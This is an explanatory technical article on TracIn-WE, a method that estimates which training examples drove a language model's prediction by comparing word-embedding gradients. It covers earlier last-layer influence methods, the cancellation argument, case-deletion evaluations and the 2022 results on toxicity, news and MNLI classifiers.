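# TracIn-WE: estimating training-data influence from word-embedding gradients

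## Influence estimation before 2022 and the habit of using only the last layer

Training-data influence estimation is the area of machine-learning research that studies which training examples made a model give a particular answer. A developer whose comment filter flags a harmless sentence as toxic might want to see the training comments most responsible, since some of them may be mislabeled. The idea comes from statistics, where R. Dennis Cook and others worked out in the 1970s and 1980s how far a single data point moves a fitted regression. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) proposed TracIn-WE, an influence estimation method for language models, in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*. They intended it as a fix for TracIn, an earlier method that practitioners usually ran on only the last layer of a network.

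A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures how wrong the network is on one example. For a classifier, it is low when the correct class gets a high probability. The gradient lists how the loss changes as each parameter changes. Each training step uses one example or a small batch to move the parameters slightly against the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. A language model's first layer, the word-embedding layer, is a table with one vector for each word or word piece. The last layer of a text classifier, the classification head, turns the model's internal representation into class scores.

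The direct way to measure the influence of a training example x on a test example x′ (the example whose prediction someone wants explained) is to retrain the model without x and see how the loss on x′ changes. This takes one training run for every training example, which is infeasible for large datasets, so researchers estimate influence instead.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020; cited in later papers as Pruthi et al.) measures influence over the actual training run. If training uses one example at a time, each step changes the loss on x′ slightly, and we can attribute that change to the example used. The idealised influence of x on x′ is the sum of the reductions in the loss on x′ over every step that used x. Summed over all the training examples, these influences equal the total fall in the loss on x′ during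 training.

Computing this exactly would require knowing the test examples while training is still going on. A first-order approximation gets around that. Let Θ stand for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and η for the learning rate. One step of training on x gives

$$\Theta_{t+1} = \Theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(x, \Theta_t).$$

For a small step, the change in the loss on x′ is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

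$$\ell(x', \Theta_{t+1}) - \ell(x', \Theta_t) \approx \nabla \ell(x', \Theta_t) \cdot (\Theta_{t+1} - \Theta_t) = -\eta_t \, \nabla \ell(x', \Theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(x, \Theta_t).$$

So training on x lowers the loss on x′ by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, a step that helps on x also helps on x′. Replaying every step is still impractical, and Garima and colleagues therefore summed over a handful of saved checkpoints c:

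$$\text{TracIn}(x, x') = \sum_{c} \eta_c \, \nabla \ell(x, \Theta_c) \cdot \nabla \ell(x', \Theta_c).$$

A training example with a positive score is a proponent of the test prediction, pushing it towards the correct class, and one with a negative score is an opponent. (Yeh and colleagues print their 2022 formulas with an extra minus sign, which contradicts the scores in their own tables.)

An invented model with two parameters illustrates the arithmetic. It scores a film review as w₁ times the count of "superb" plus w₂ times the count of "dull". The target is +1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one, and the loss is half the squared error. Training review A is good and consists of the single word "superb", while training review B is bad and consists of the single word "dull". The test review, "superb, never dull", is good. Both parameters start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and one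 pass over A and then B takes them to (0.1, −0.1). The checkpoints are the parameters before and after that pass.

| Review | Gradient at (0, 0) | Gradient at (0.1, −0.1) | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | |
| A | (−1, 0) | (−0.9, 0) | 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 0.9) | 0.1 × (−1 − 0.9) = −0.19 |

A is a proponent and B is an opponent. Their scores sum to zero, which is consistent with the model's output for the test review, which is 0 at both checkpoints. The approximation is close: the formula predicts that the first step on A lowers the test loss by 0.1, and the actual drop is 0.095, from 0.5 to 0.405.

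Garima and colleagues checked the same approximation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Across training steps and 100 test images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.978. The choice of checkpoints is less reliable. The formula assumes that training visits each example once between consecutive checkpoints, and a 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists the reliance on selected checkpoints as a threat to accuracy. Garima and colleagues advise picking checkpoints where the loss is still falling steadily, because gradients after convergence are tiny and the final model alone can give noisy scores. But for many publicly released models, outsiders have only the final checkpoint.

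### Influence functions and representer points

TracIn had two well-known predecessors. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, stayed close to the retraining question. They asked how the trained parameters would shift if x counted for slightly more in the training loss, and used a classical result from robust statistics to answer without retraining. With the sign turned so that proponents score positive, their estimate is

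$$\text{Inf}(x, x') = \nabla \ell(x', \Theta)^{T} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(x, \Theta).$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse accounts for how much the loss on the other training examples would rise as the parameters move. A training example gets a larger score if it pushes the parameters in a direction that barely raises that loss.

The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and a model that has reached the bottom. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang tested the method on an image network that had not converged, adding a correction term to the Hessian. The predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86, which is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

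*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), another survey, explains that earlier methods define influence by changing the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters through training. Because the definitions differ, the scores can legitimately disagree. If a dataset contains near copies of the same sentence, deleting one changes almost nothing, so an accurate influence function gives each copy a score near zero, but TracIn credits every copy for the training steps that used it.

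Representer points, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, rest on a short piece of algebra about the last layer. Let a(x) be the final activations, the vector that enters the classification head, and let f_j be the score for class j. Add a penalty of λ times the squared size of the last-layer weights to the loss, and train until the gradient on those weights is zero. At that point the penalty exactly balances the pull of the n training examples, so the weights equal a weighted sum of the training activations. Substituting that sum into the formula for the test score gives

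$$f_j(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \, a(x_i) \cdot a(x'), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n} \frac{\partial \ell(x_i)}{\partial f_j}.$$

Each term in the sum is one training example's contribution to the class score. The decomposition is exact, but it requires a penalised last layer trained to high precision, so the model it explains may differ from the one the developer started with. It explains a class score, whereas the other two methods explain the loss.

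All three formulas have the same shape. The parameters affect the loss only through the model's outputs f, so the chain rule splits each gradient into two factors: how the outputs respond to the parameters, and how the loss responds to the outputs. Yeh and colleagues used this in 2022 to write every method as

$$I(x, x') = L(x) \, S(x, x') \, L(x').$$

S measures how similar the model's representations of the two examples are. The L terms measure how sensitive the loss is to the outputs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that sensitivity is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so it is large for examples the model gets wrong.

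| Method | Similarity term S(x, x′) | Loss terms |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | dot product of the output gradients of x and x′ | ∂ℓ/∂f at x and at x′ |
| Influence functions | the same product with H⁻¹ in the middle | ∂ℓ/∂f at x and at x′ |
| Representer points | a(x) · a(x′) | α at x, and 1 at x′ |

A training example can therefore score highly either because it resembles the test example or because its own loss is large, which has nothing to do with the test example.

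### Why practitioners settled on the last layer

Researchers used only the last layer mainly because including more layers took too much time and memory. Inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p parameters. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters. Storing its full Hessian would take about 12 petabytes. Approximate influence functions took around five minutes per test example on the top five layers, and under a hundredth of a second on the last linear layer. For the 1,821 test sentences of a standard sentiment dataset, the five-layer version would take about six days.

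TracIn needs no Hessian, but a full gradient has one entry per parameter. For a model with about 110 million parameters, a gradient stored at four bytes per entry takes about 440 megabytes for each training example at each checkpoint.

All three methods had a last-layer version from the start. Representer points use only the last layer by construction. When Koh and Liang compared image classifiers, they froze all but the top layer of a large network. Garima and colleagues used the whole network for their 240,000-parameter MNIST model, but only the final layer for their larger image models and for text. Yeh and colleagues observed in 2022 that authors often didn't state this choice, so it was visible only in their code.

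On the last layer the similarity term becomes very simple. The head computes f = Wa, where W is its weight matrix. The weight in row j and column k affects the loss only by multiplying a_k on its way into f_j, so its gradient is ∂ℓ/∂f_j times a_k. Multiply the gradients of two examples entry by entry, add up, and the double sum factorises. Leaving out the learning rate and the sum over checkpoints:

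$$\text{TracIn-Last}(x, x') = \big( a(x) \cdot a(x') \big) \left( \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial f} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell(x')}{\partial f} \right).$$

Two short dot products replace one over the entire weight matrix. One of them measures the similarity of the two texts only by whether their final activations point the same way. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues blamed this term for poor estimates.

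Earlier work gave reasons to doubt that the last layer is enough. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues pointed out that choosing layers adds another setting to tune, and cited work by Feldman and Zhang in which estimates from one layer differed from those of the full model. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that BERT's last linear layer ranked training examples much as its top five layers did, and went on to use only the last. Their result is limited support for doing so, because the comparison left out everything below the top five layers, including the word embeddings.

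Researchers still use this shortcut with models newer than BERT. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) describe restricting the calculation to certain layers as a common workaround, with little agreement on which layers to use.

### Checking an influence method

Nobody knows the true influences, so each test has to compare the estimates with a stand-in. Koh and Liang used leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example, trains the model again, and compares the change in test loss with the prediction. This works well for a convex model, because training reaches the same solution from any starting point. For neural networks, leave-one-out scores are unstable. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small image classifiers on about a thousand examples and computed the scores repeatedly, changing only the random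 initialisation. On MNIST, the average correlation between two runs was 0.04 for leave-one-out scores and 0.78 for scores from TracIn's checkpoint version. An estimate can hardly be expected to match leave-one-out scores that vary this much between runs, and K and Søgaard argued for averaging scores over many model states.

Another test, which takes less computation, uses self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss, to find mislabelled examples. A mislabelled example tends to be an outlier that the model fits only by training on it, so its self-influence should be high. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ranked the training images by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the altered images, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. This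 result is useful for cleaning datasets, but it is weak evidence of whether a method can find the training examples behind a particular test prediction, because the test only measures each example's influence on itself.

Yeh and colleagues preferred case deletion for their 2022 paper. Rank the training examples by their influence on x′, remove the top k proponents, retrain, and record the change in the probability that the model gives to the correct class c of x′. Then do the same with the top k opponents. Writing p_c for that probability, and Θ₊ₖ and Θ₋ₖ for the parameters after retraining without the proponents and without the opponents:

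$$\text{DEL}_{+}(x', k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, p_c(x', \Theta_{+k}) - p_c(x', \Theta) \,\big], \qquad \text{DEL}_{-}(x', k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, p_c(x', \Theta_{-k}) - p_c(x', \Theta) \,\big].$$

The 𝔼 denotes an average over repeated retrainings. If removing 50 proponents lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 on average, DEL+ at k = 50 is −0.10. A good method should make DEL+ strongly negative and DEL− strongly positive. AUC-DEL+ and AUC-DEL− are the averages of DEL+ and DEL− over several values of k, so the experimenter doesn't have to justify a single cut-off.

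Yeh and colleagues removed training examples in groups, reasoning that a developer who wants to fix a wrong prediction usually has to change more than one. They averaged over retrainings because of the instability K and Søgaard had found. Removing groups also helps with near copies, which tend to get similar scores and so are removed together.

The measured effect can depend heavily on how many examples are removed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had run a similar test on the sentiment data with last-layer influence functions. Removing the 50 examples ranked most influential lowered the probability of the originally predicted class by 0.054, compared with 0.028 for 50 random examples. Removing the top 500 lowered it by 0.526, compared with 0.021 for 500 random examples.

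The drawback of case deletion is the amount of compute it requires. Yeh and colleagues report that comparing six methods on 40 test examples, with ten values of k and ten retrainings for each, took 48,000 fine-tuning runs of 10 to 20 GPU-minutes each. That is 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours for a small version of BERT.

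## The 2022 argument and the word-embedding method

### The first explanation: "reductive" representations

The explanation for TracIn-Last's poor estimates changed during 2022. In *First is Better Than Last for Training Data Influence*, first released as a preprint in February, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) suspected that the final activations are too "reductive". They thought that by the last layer, the network has discarded so much detail about the words that comparing two sentences' activations no longer measures how similar the sentences are.

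They had noticed that TracIn-Last returned much the same training examples regardless of the test example. On a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, they took the top proponent of one test comment and looked for it in the rankings for 40 random test comments. It was among the top 20 proponents or top 20 opponents for 39 of them.

TracIn-Last multiplies a similarity term by loss terms, and in a test with 50,000 training comments, the loss affected the ranking more than similarity did. Of the top 100 examples by TracIn-Last, 49 on average were also in the top 100 by the training example's loss term alone, which ignores the test example. Only 22 were in the top 100 by the similarity term a(x) · a(x′). Two unrelated top-100 lists would share about 0.2 examples on average, so similarity still had some effect.

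They then replaced a(x) · a(x′) with TF-IDF similarity, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight, and kept the loss terms unchanged. The altered score did better in case deletion. This is good evidence that the similarity term is the weak part of TracIn-Last. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because the activations might still hold plenty of information about the wording in directions that contribute little to a plain dot product.

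Later versions of the paper opened with a different explanation, the cancellation effect, and by October the older account was in an appendix.

### The second explanation: cancellation

An influence method divides a change in test loss among the training examples. If most of the shares are large but have opposite signs, they nearly cancel out, even though each looks important on its own.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, f(x) = x · w + b. Training example i has the value 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature, so each weight w_i affects the prediction for only one training example. Setting w_i to the target y_i and b to 0 fits the data perfectly. If the bias b starts at 0 and stays there throughout training, removing it would not change the model. But b enters every prediction, so most training examples have a nonzero gradient on it. b stays at 0 because those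 gradients sum to zero. TracIn, however, multiplies each training gradient by the test gradient separately, so the bias still contributes to almost every score.

A hypothetical case with two training examples shows the size of the problem. Their targets are +1 and −1, the loss is half the squared error, all parameters start at zero, and each step uses both examples. The test example is a copy of example 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the only checkpoint is taken before training starts.

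| Training example | Score through the weights | Score through b | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (target +1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Example 2 (target −1) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Example 2 shares no features with the test example, and a fully trained model predicts +1 for the test example whether or not example 2 is in the training data. Yet example 2 is classed as an opponent, with a score half the size of example 1's.

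That score partly reflects a real effect, though. Without example 2, the bias would no longer stay at 0. It would help to fit example 1, and the loss on the test example would fall faster early in training. So a parameter can be irrelevant to the finished model and still matter once the training data changes. The linear model shows how cancellation can mislead, but it doesn't prove that parameters that barely move are useless for estimating influence.

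Yeh and colleagues argue that the last layer of a language model behaves somewhat like the bias, because it contains "shared logic". Most training examples use the same final activations, so most have sizeable gradients on the same weights. But a row of the word-embedding table gets a gradient only from examples that contain its word.

To measure the effect for a set of weights W, Yeh and colleagues defined the cancellation ratio:

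$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c \left\lVert \partial \ell(x_i) / \partial W_c \right\rVert}{\sum_c \left\lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \right\rVert}.$$

The numerator adds up the sizes of the updates from individual training examples at each checkpoint c, and the denominator adds up how far the weights moved between checkpoints. For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and two training examples have gradients of +5 and −4 for a single weight. The updates have sizes 0.5 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9, but they are in opposite directions, so the weight moves by only 0.1 and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If the gradients were +5 and +4, the weight would move by 0.9 and the ratio would be 1. The ratio is infinite for the unused bias.

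The ratio is useful for comparing layers of one model, but its absolute size means little. Training usually averages the gradients over a batch, which shrinks the movement in the denominator but leaves the sum in the numerator unchanged. A batch of 32 would therefore inflate every layer's ratio about 32-fold.

In an earlier version, Yeh and colleagues measured cancellation in the influence scores instead of the weights. They summed the absolute scores over all pairs of training and test examples and divided by the absolute value of the sum of the signed scores. For the two scores in the table above, that gives 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. Figures from the two definitions aren't comparable, even though both are called the "cancellation ratio".

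Neither definition shows whether cancellation makes the estimates worse. Vitel and Chhabra later found at most a weak correlation between C(W) and performance.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the last layer has lost the wording, any similarity measure that keeps the wording should help. If the problem is cancellation, it should help to leave out parameters with high cancellation ratios, even when they make up a small part of the network and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Both explanations favor the word-embedding layer, since each row belongs to a particular word and most rows get gradients from few examples. A good result for TracIn-WE therefore can't show which explanation is right.

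### Building TracIn-WE

TracIn-WE is the TracIn formula restricted to the word-embedding table, Θ_WE. Leaving out the learning rate and the sum over checkpoints, as for TracIn-Last, it is

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(x, x') = \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \Theta_{\text{WE}}} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell(x')}{\partial \Theta_{\text{WE}}}.$$

Using the word-embedding layer saves time because almost all of its gradient is zero for any one sentence. The embedding table of BERT-base has about 23 million parameters, a fifth of the whole model, but the model uses only the rows for the words in the sentence it is processing. Changing the row for "piano" can't affect the loss on a sentence without "piano", so the gradient on that row is zero.

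A product of two gradients is zero whenever either of them is. A row can therefore contribute only if its word occurs in both the training sentence and the test sentence, and the formula reduces to a sum over shared words:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(x, x') = \sum_{\text{shared words } w} g_w(x) \cdot g_w(x').$$

Here g_w(x) is the gradient of the loss on x with respect to the row for word w. Yeh and colleagues call each term in the sum the word gradient similarity. If a word occurs several times in a sentence, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at each position. "Word" here includes word pieces, the fragments that BERT's tokeniser splits rarer words into.

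In another invented example, the training review is "dull slow film", the test review is "dull film", and each word embedding has two numbers.

| Word | Gradient in the training review | Gradient in the test review | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| film | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01 |
| slow | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The score is 3.99, and nearly all of it comes from "dull". Both reviews also contain "film", but the loss hardly depends on it, so its gradients are small. "Slow" matters in the training review but contributes nothing to the score, because the test review doesn't contain it.

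Yeh and colleagues built the method on TracIn because representer points work only on the last layer and influence functions would need a Hessian for the entire embedding table.

### How the gradients carry context

The formula takes context into account, even though it looks like simple word matching. A word's embedding is the same vector wherever the word appears, so it can't distinguish "not good" from "not only good". The gradient on that embedding can, because the chain rule works back from the loss through every layer above the embeddings, and what those layers do depends on the rest of the sentence.

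Yeh and colleagues tested this with the word "not" in made-up examples for MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for classifying whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Their reference pair has the premise that a man is very annoying and the hypothesis "I do not like him", which counts as entailment. They computed the word gradient similarity for "not" between this pair and three others, using an existing model that classified all the examples correctly, with probabilities between 0.65 and 0.93.

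| Other pair | Label | Similarity for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading is boring; "I do not like to read" | Entailment | 0.34 |
| Reading is boring; the speaker does "not hate" books | Contradiction | −0.12 |
| A girl "not only" played the piano early but also learned to compose; she started music long ago | Entailment | −0.05 |

The gradient on "not" was similar in size in all four pairs, so the differences in similarity come mainly from its direction. When "not" is a real negation, the similarity is clearly positive if the labels agree and negative if they differ. The similarity is close to zero when "not" is part of "not only", which negates nothing.

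These examples show that the gradients can reflect context, but four invented pairs are too few to show how reliably they do so. The gap between −0.12 and −0.05 is small, and the pair that scored 0.34 repeats most of the reference hypothesis, so its high score may reflect the similar phrasing as well as the negation.

TracIn-WE can also measure influence between sentences that share no words. BERT and similar models add a start token and an end token to every input, so every pair of examples shares at least these two rows of the embedding table. Because the gradients for these rows pass through all the higher layers, Yeh and colleagues expected them to reflect the meaning of the whole input.

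They took a version of the reference pair with "don't like" and compared it with two other entailment pairs. One was about a woman who finds reading boring and "doesn't love to read", and the other was about the piano. The start and end tokens gave a similarity of 1.15 for the reading pair and −0.05 for the piano pair. (Yeh and colleagues describe the pairs as having no words in common. The reading pair does share the word "is", but the 1.15 comes from the two tokens alone.)

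This feature is in tension with the argument from cancellation. Every training example has a gradient on the start and end tokens, just as every example in the linear model has one on the bias. If the last layer is unreliable because its parameters are widely shared, the embedding rows for these two tokens should be among the least reliable in the table, yet TracIn-WE depends on them whenever the wording differs.

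### Breaking a score down by word

Because TracIn-WE is a sum over words, it also shows which words connect a training example and a test example. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a training comment, labeled non-toxic, that accuses someone of being "too lazy to fix tags" and continues "end it. kill it now". They scored its influence on two toxic test comments. One tells the reader "you are too lazy to remember anything", and the other mentions "the lazy days of summer" before politely suggesting suicide ("end one's life").

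| Shared word or token | "Too lazy" test comment | "Lazy days" test comment |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| End token | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| to | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| lazy | −7.6 | −0.25 |
| you | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| end | −0.3 | −3.12 |
| too | −0.3 | not shared |
| Sum of the listed values | −9.00 | −2.98 |
| Total printed in the paper | −9.2 | −3.45 |

The training comment is an opponent of both test comments. "Lazy" accounts for most of the score in the test comment that uses it as an insult. In the comment about lazy summer days, "lazy" contributes very little, and nearly all the influence comes from "end".

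The listed values don't quite add up to the printed totals. Rounding could just about explain the gap of 0.2 for the "too lazy" comment, but not the gap of 0.47 for the "lazy days" comment. Punctuation may account for some of the larger gap, because the "lazy days" comment and the training comment both contain commas, which the breakdown leaves out.

A breakdown like this helps developers repair training data, because they can edit or mask the one word responsible instead of deleting a whole example. It can also reveal odd matches that a score for the whole example would not. In one of the paper's toxicity examples, the test comment contains the word "assimilating", and the most influential word for its top two proponents and top two opponents is "ass". One of those proponents is a polite message about the French politician François Asselineau. The tokeniser presumably split both "assimilating"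 and "Asselineau" into pieces that begin with "ass".

### Variants

Storing one gradient vector for every word in every training example takes a lot of space when the texts are long. Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation, TracIn-WE-Topk, that keeps only the k positions in each text with the largest gradients:

$$g_w^{\text{top-}k}(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k(x),\; x^i = w} \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial x^i}.$$

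Here xⁱ is the word at position i. They set k to 10 throughout and didn't tune it. The gradient for one word embedding in BERT-base has 768 numbers, so ten of these gradients take about 31 kilobytes at four bytes per number, compared with 440 megabytes for the model's full gradient. The approximation also stops common words with small gradients from building up a large score through repetition.

Another variant, TracIn-WE-Syn, allows matches between different words. The start and end tokens can link two sentences with different wording, but their contribution can't be traced to any particular word. TracIn-WE-Syn treats two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their embeddings (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) is above 0.7. One word might then match several others, so the method uses the one-to-one pairing of the top ten words in each text that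 gives the largest total word gradient similarity, ignoring signs. Finding this pairing is a standard assignment problem that existing software solves quickly.

Yeh and colleagues concluded that synonym matching added little in case deletion. In an earlier version of their results, every TracIn-WE-Syn score was within 0.01 of the score for exact matching. The TracIn-WE-Syn scores in the October table are much weaker, which contradicts the text beside the table and may be a copying error.

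### Computational cost

Once the gradients are stored, scoring m training examples against n test examples takes on the order of mnod operations, where d is the embedding length and o is the average number of shared words, which Yeh and colleagues say is typically below 5. This count doesn't depend on the vocabulary size, v. Influence functions on the same layer would take on the order of mnd²v² + d³v³ operations. BERT-base's embedding table has dv = 23 million parameters, so the d³v³ term alone is about 10²² operations.

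Yeh and colleagues also measured run times on a small convolutional text classifier, using 50,000 training examples and 10 test examples. The classifier's embedding layer had 3.2 million parameters, its second convolutional layer had 6,400, and its last layer had 440. The final column below combines their two measurements into a total run time.

| Method | Preparation per training example (seconds) | Time per pair (seconds) | Total for 50,000 × 10 pairs |
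|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-WE | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 400 seconds |
| TracIn, second convolutional layer | 0.004 | 0.00003 | 215 seconds |
| TracIn-Last | 0.003 | 0.000008 | 154 seconds |
| Influence functions, second convolutional layer | 3.52 | 0.1 | about 63 hours |
| Influence functions, last layer | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 110 seconds |

TracIn-WE took 50 times as long as TracIn-Last per pair, probably in part because it has to find the shared words first. The whole job took only 2.6 times as long, since computing the gradients takes about as long for both methods. The difference grows with the number of test examples. For 1,000, TracIn-WE would need about five and a half hours and TracIn-Last about nine minutes.

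## What the 2022 experiments found

### Leaving out the parameters that cancel most

Yeh and colleagues tested the cancellation argument on a small convolutional network, which classifies a text by sliding short filters along its words. They trained it from scratch on AG News, a collection of news items in four classes (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). The network's biases, the constants it adds to the output of each layer, had a cancellation ratio of 16,789. The ratio for its weights was 2,555. Dropping the 102 bias parameters from the TracIn sum improved the case-deletion scores, although the rest of the calculation stayed the same. (The paper's text appears to swap the labels AUC-DEL+ and AUC-DEL− when it reports this result, judging by the table that follows.)

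This is the most direct support for the cancellation argument in the paper, but it also fits the older explanation, in which the fault lies with the similarity term. In the last layer, f = Wa + b, so the gradient on the bias b is simply ∂ℓ/∂f. The bias therefore adds

$$\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial f} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell(x')}{\partial f}$$

to the TracIn score, with no similarity term at all. Two training examples with the same label and the same error get the same contribution from it, whatever their texts are about. Dropping it gives similarity more weight in the ranking, and that might help even if the bias had moved a long way during training.

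Yeh and colleagues then compared the network's layers one at a time, and the first did better than the last. In an earlier version of the paper, TracIn-WE scored −0.077 on AUC-DEL+ and 0.045 on AUC-DEL− for a convolutional network on AG News, while TracIn-Last scored −0.016 and −0.032. TracIn-Last's AUC-DEL− score has the wrong sign, meaning that removing the supposed opponents made the correct class less likely.

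The results for different layers don't fully fit the cancellation explanation, though. The third layer had a higher cancellation ratio than the last, so cancellation doesn't simply grow towards the output. TracIn computed on all the layers also matched the first layer on AUC-DEL−, even though its sum included every parameter that should be avoided under the cancellation explanation. If those parameters mostly added noise, including them should have worsened both scores somewhat.

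### The main deletion tests

The main experiments used fine-tuned language models on three datasets. For each test example, method and removal size, Yeh and colleagues retrained the model ten times and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Model | Training examples | Test examples | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | "BERT-small" | 50,000 | 40 | 10 to 100, in tens |
| AG News | "BERT-small" | 50,000 | 100 | 10 to 100, in tens |
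| MNLI | BERT-base | about 393,000 | 30 | 11 sizes from 20 to 5,000 |

Half of the 40 Toxicity examples were toxic and half were non-toxic, and the model classified comments with 96% accuracy. TracIn used three to five checkpoints at which the loss was still falling. MNLI required so much computation that the experiments covered only three methods on it. Even so, it took 19,800 fine-tuning runs of about 320 TPU-minutes each, or roughly 105,600 TPU-hours (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips).

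In the table below, the Toxicity and AG News scores for BERT come from the October version of the paper, and the other scores come from an earlier version. The TF-IDF control is TracIn-Last with TF-IDF similarity in place of its own similarity term.

| Dataset and model | Score | TracIn-Last | TF-IDF control | TracIn-WE | TracIn-WE-Topk (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT | AUC-DEL+ | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 | −0.099 |
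| | AUC-DEL− | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.149 | 0.151 |
| AG News, BERT | AUC-DEL+ | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 | −0.174 |
| | AUC-DEL− | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.130 | 0.131 |
| AG News, convolutional | AUC-DEL+ | −0.016 | −0.072 | −0.077 | −0.094 |
| | AUC-DEL− | −0.032 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| MNLI, BERT | AUC-DEL+ | 0.006 | −0.004 | not tested | −0.198 |
| | AUC-DEL− | 0.026 | 0.005 | not tested | 0.169 |

On Toxicity and AG News with BERT, TracIn-WE's effects were between 4.6 and 7.9 times as large as TracIn-Last's. Removing its top proponents on Toxicity lowered the probability of the correct class by ten percentage points on average, though at most 100 of the 50,000 comments were removed. Keeping only ten word positions per text barely weakened the effects on BERT.

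The gap between TracIn-WE and TracIn-Last was widest on MNLI. TracIn-Last's two scores there had standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.026, so neither was distinguishable from zero. Yeh and colleagues note that removing 60 examples chosen by the synonym variant of TracIn-WE changed the prediction more than removing 5,000 chosen by TracIn-Last.

The other last-layer methods did no better. On Toxicity, last-layer influence functions scored −0.008 and 0.014, and representer points scored −0.008 and 0.021. Three different formulas all did badly on the last layer, which suggests that the problem is the layer rather than something specific to TracIn. But the BERT experiments didn't include influence functions on any other layer, so they don't show whether that method would have improved too.

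None of these comparisons includes the removal of random examples. This matters most for the small scores, because removing random examples also lowered the probability slightly in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test. Subtracting AUC-DEL+ from AUC-DEL− partly corrects for this, since any drift common to all the retrained models cancels out. On Toxicity the difference is 0.036 for TracIn-Last and 0.249 for TracIn-WE, so TracIn-WE has the advantage on this measure too.

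### How much of the gain is word matching?

The TF-IDF control tests whether TracIn-WE did well merely because it finds training texts with the same words as the test text. On the two BERT classifiers for Toxicity and AG News, TF-IDF closed about 30% to 60% of the gap between TracIn-Last and TracIn-WE, depending on the score. Word matching therefore accounts for a good part of the improvement, and anyone using TracIn-Last on a similar classifier in 2022 could have got much of the benefit from TF-IDF, a decades-old technique.

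TracIn-WE was still 1.5 to 2.4 times as effective as the control. On MNLI, the control had almost no effect, while TracIn-WE-Topk had its largest. This makes sense because whether one sentence entails another depends on how the two relate, and two sentence pairs can share a topic without sharing that relation.

A method that matched words by their importance to the model, but ignored the direction of their gradients, might do nearly as well as TracIn-WE. The control doesn't rule this out, because TF-IDF weights a word by its rarity, whereas TracIn-WE weights it by how strongly the loss depends on it. Yeh and colleagues didn't test such a method, so the deletion results alone can't show how much the gradients' sensitivity to context contributes.

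On the convolutional network, the control nearly matched TracIn-WE and beat the top-10 version on AUC-DEL−. That network processes only short stretches of text, so its gradients may have had less context to carry.

### Small models and uncertain margins

The checkpoint that Yeh and colleagues link to for "BERT-small" comes from Google's *BERT Miniatures* family, which lists that size as BERT-Tiny. It has two transformer layers and represents each word by 128 numbers. Google's BERT-Small has four layers and 512 numbers per word, and BERT-base has twelve layers and 768.

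This affects how far the Toxicity and AG News results generalise. A two-layer network has little between its first and last layers, so it reveals little about which depth works best. It may also favour word-based methods. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Google reports a score of 0 for BERT-Tiny and 27.8 for BERT-Small. A model that captures so little sentence structure probably relies heavily on individual words, which would help a method that matches words. The MNLI result is therefore important, as it is the only test on a deeper BERT model with a clear margin.

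The October version also reports a Toxicity test on RoBERTa-base, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT-base. TracIn-WE's gains there were small relative to the standard deviations, so the test gives the claim little extra support. The standard deviations ranged from 0.013 to 0.027 across the methods and scores, compared with 0.002 to 0.006 for the small BERT model.

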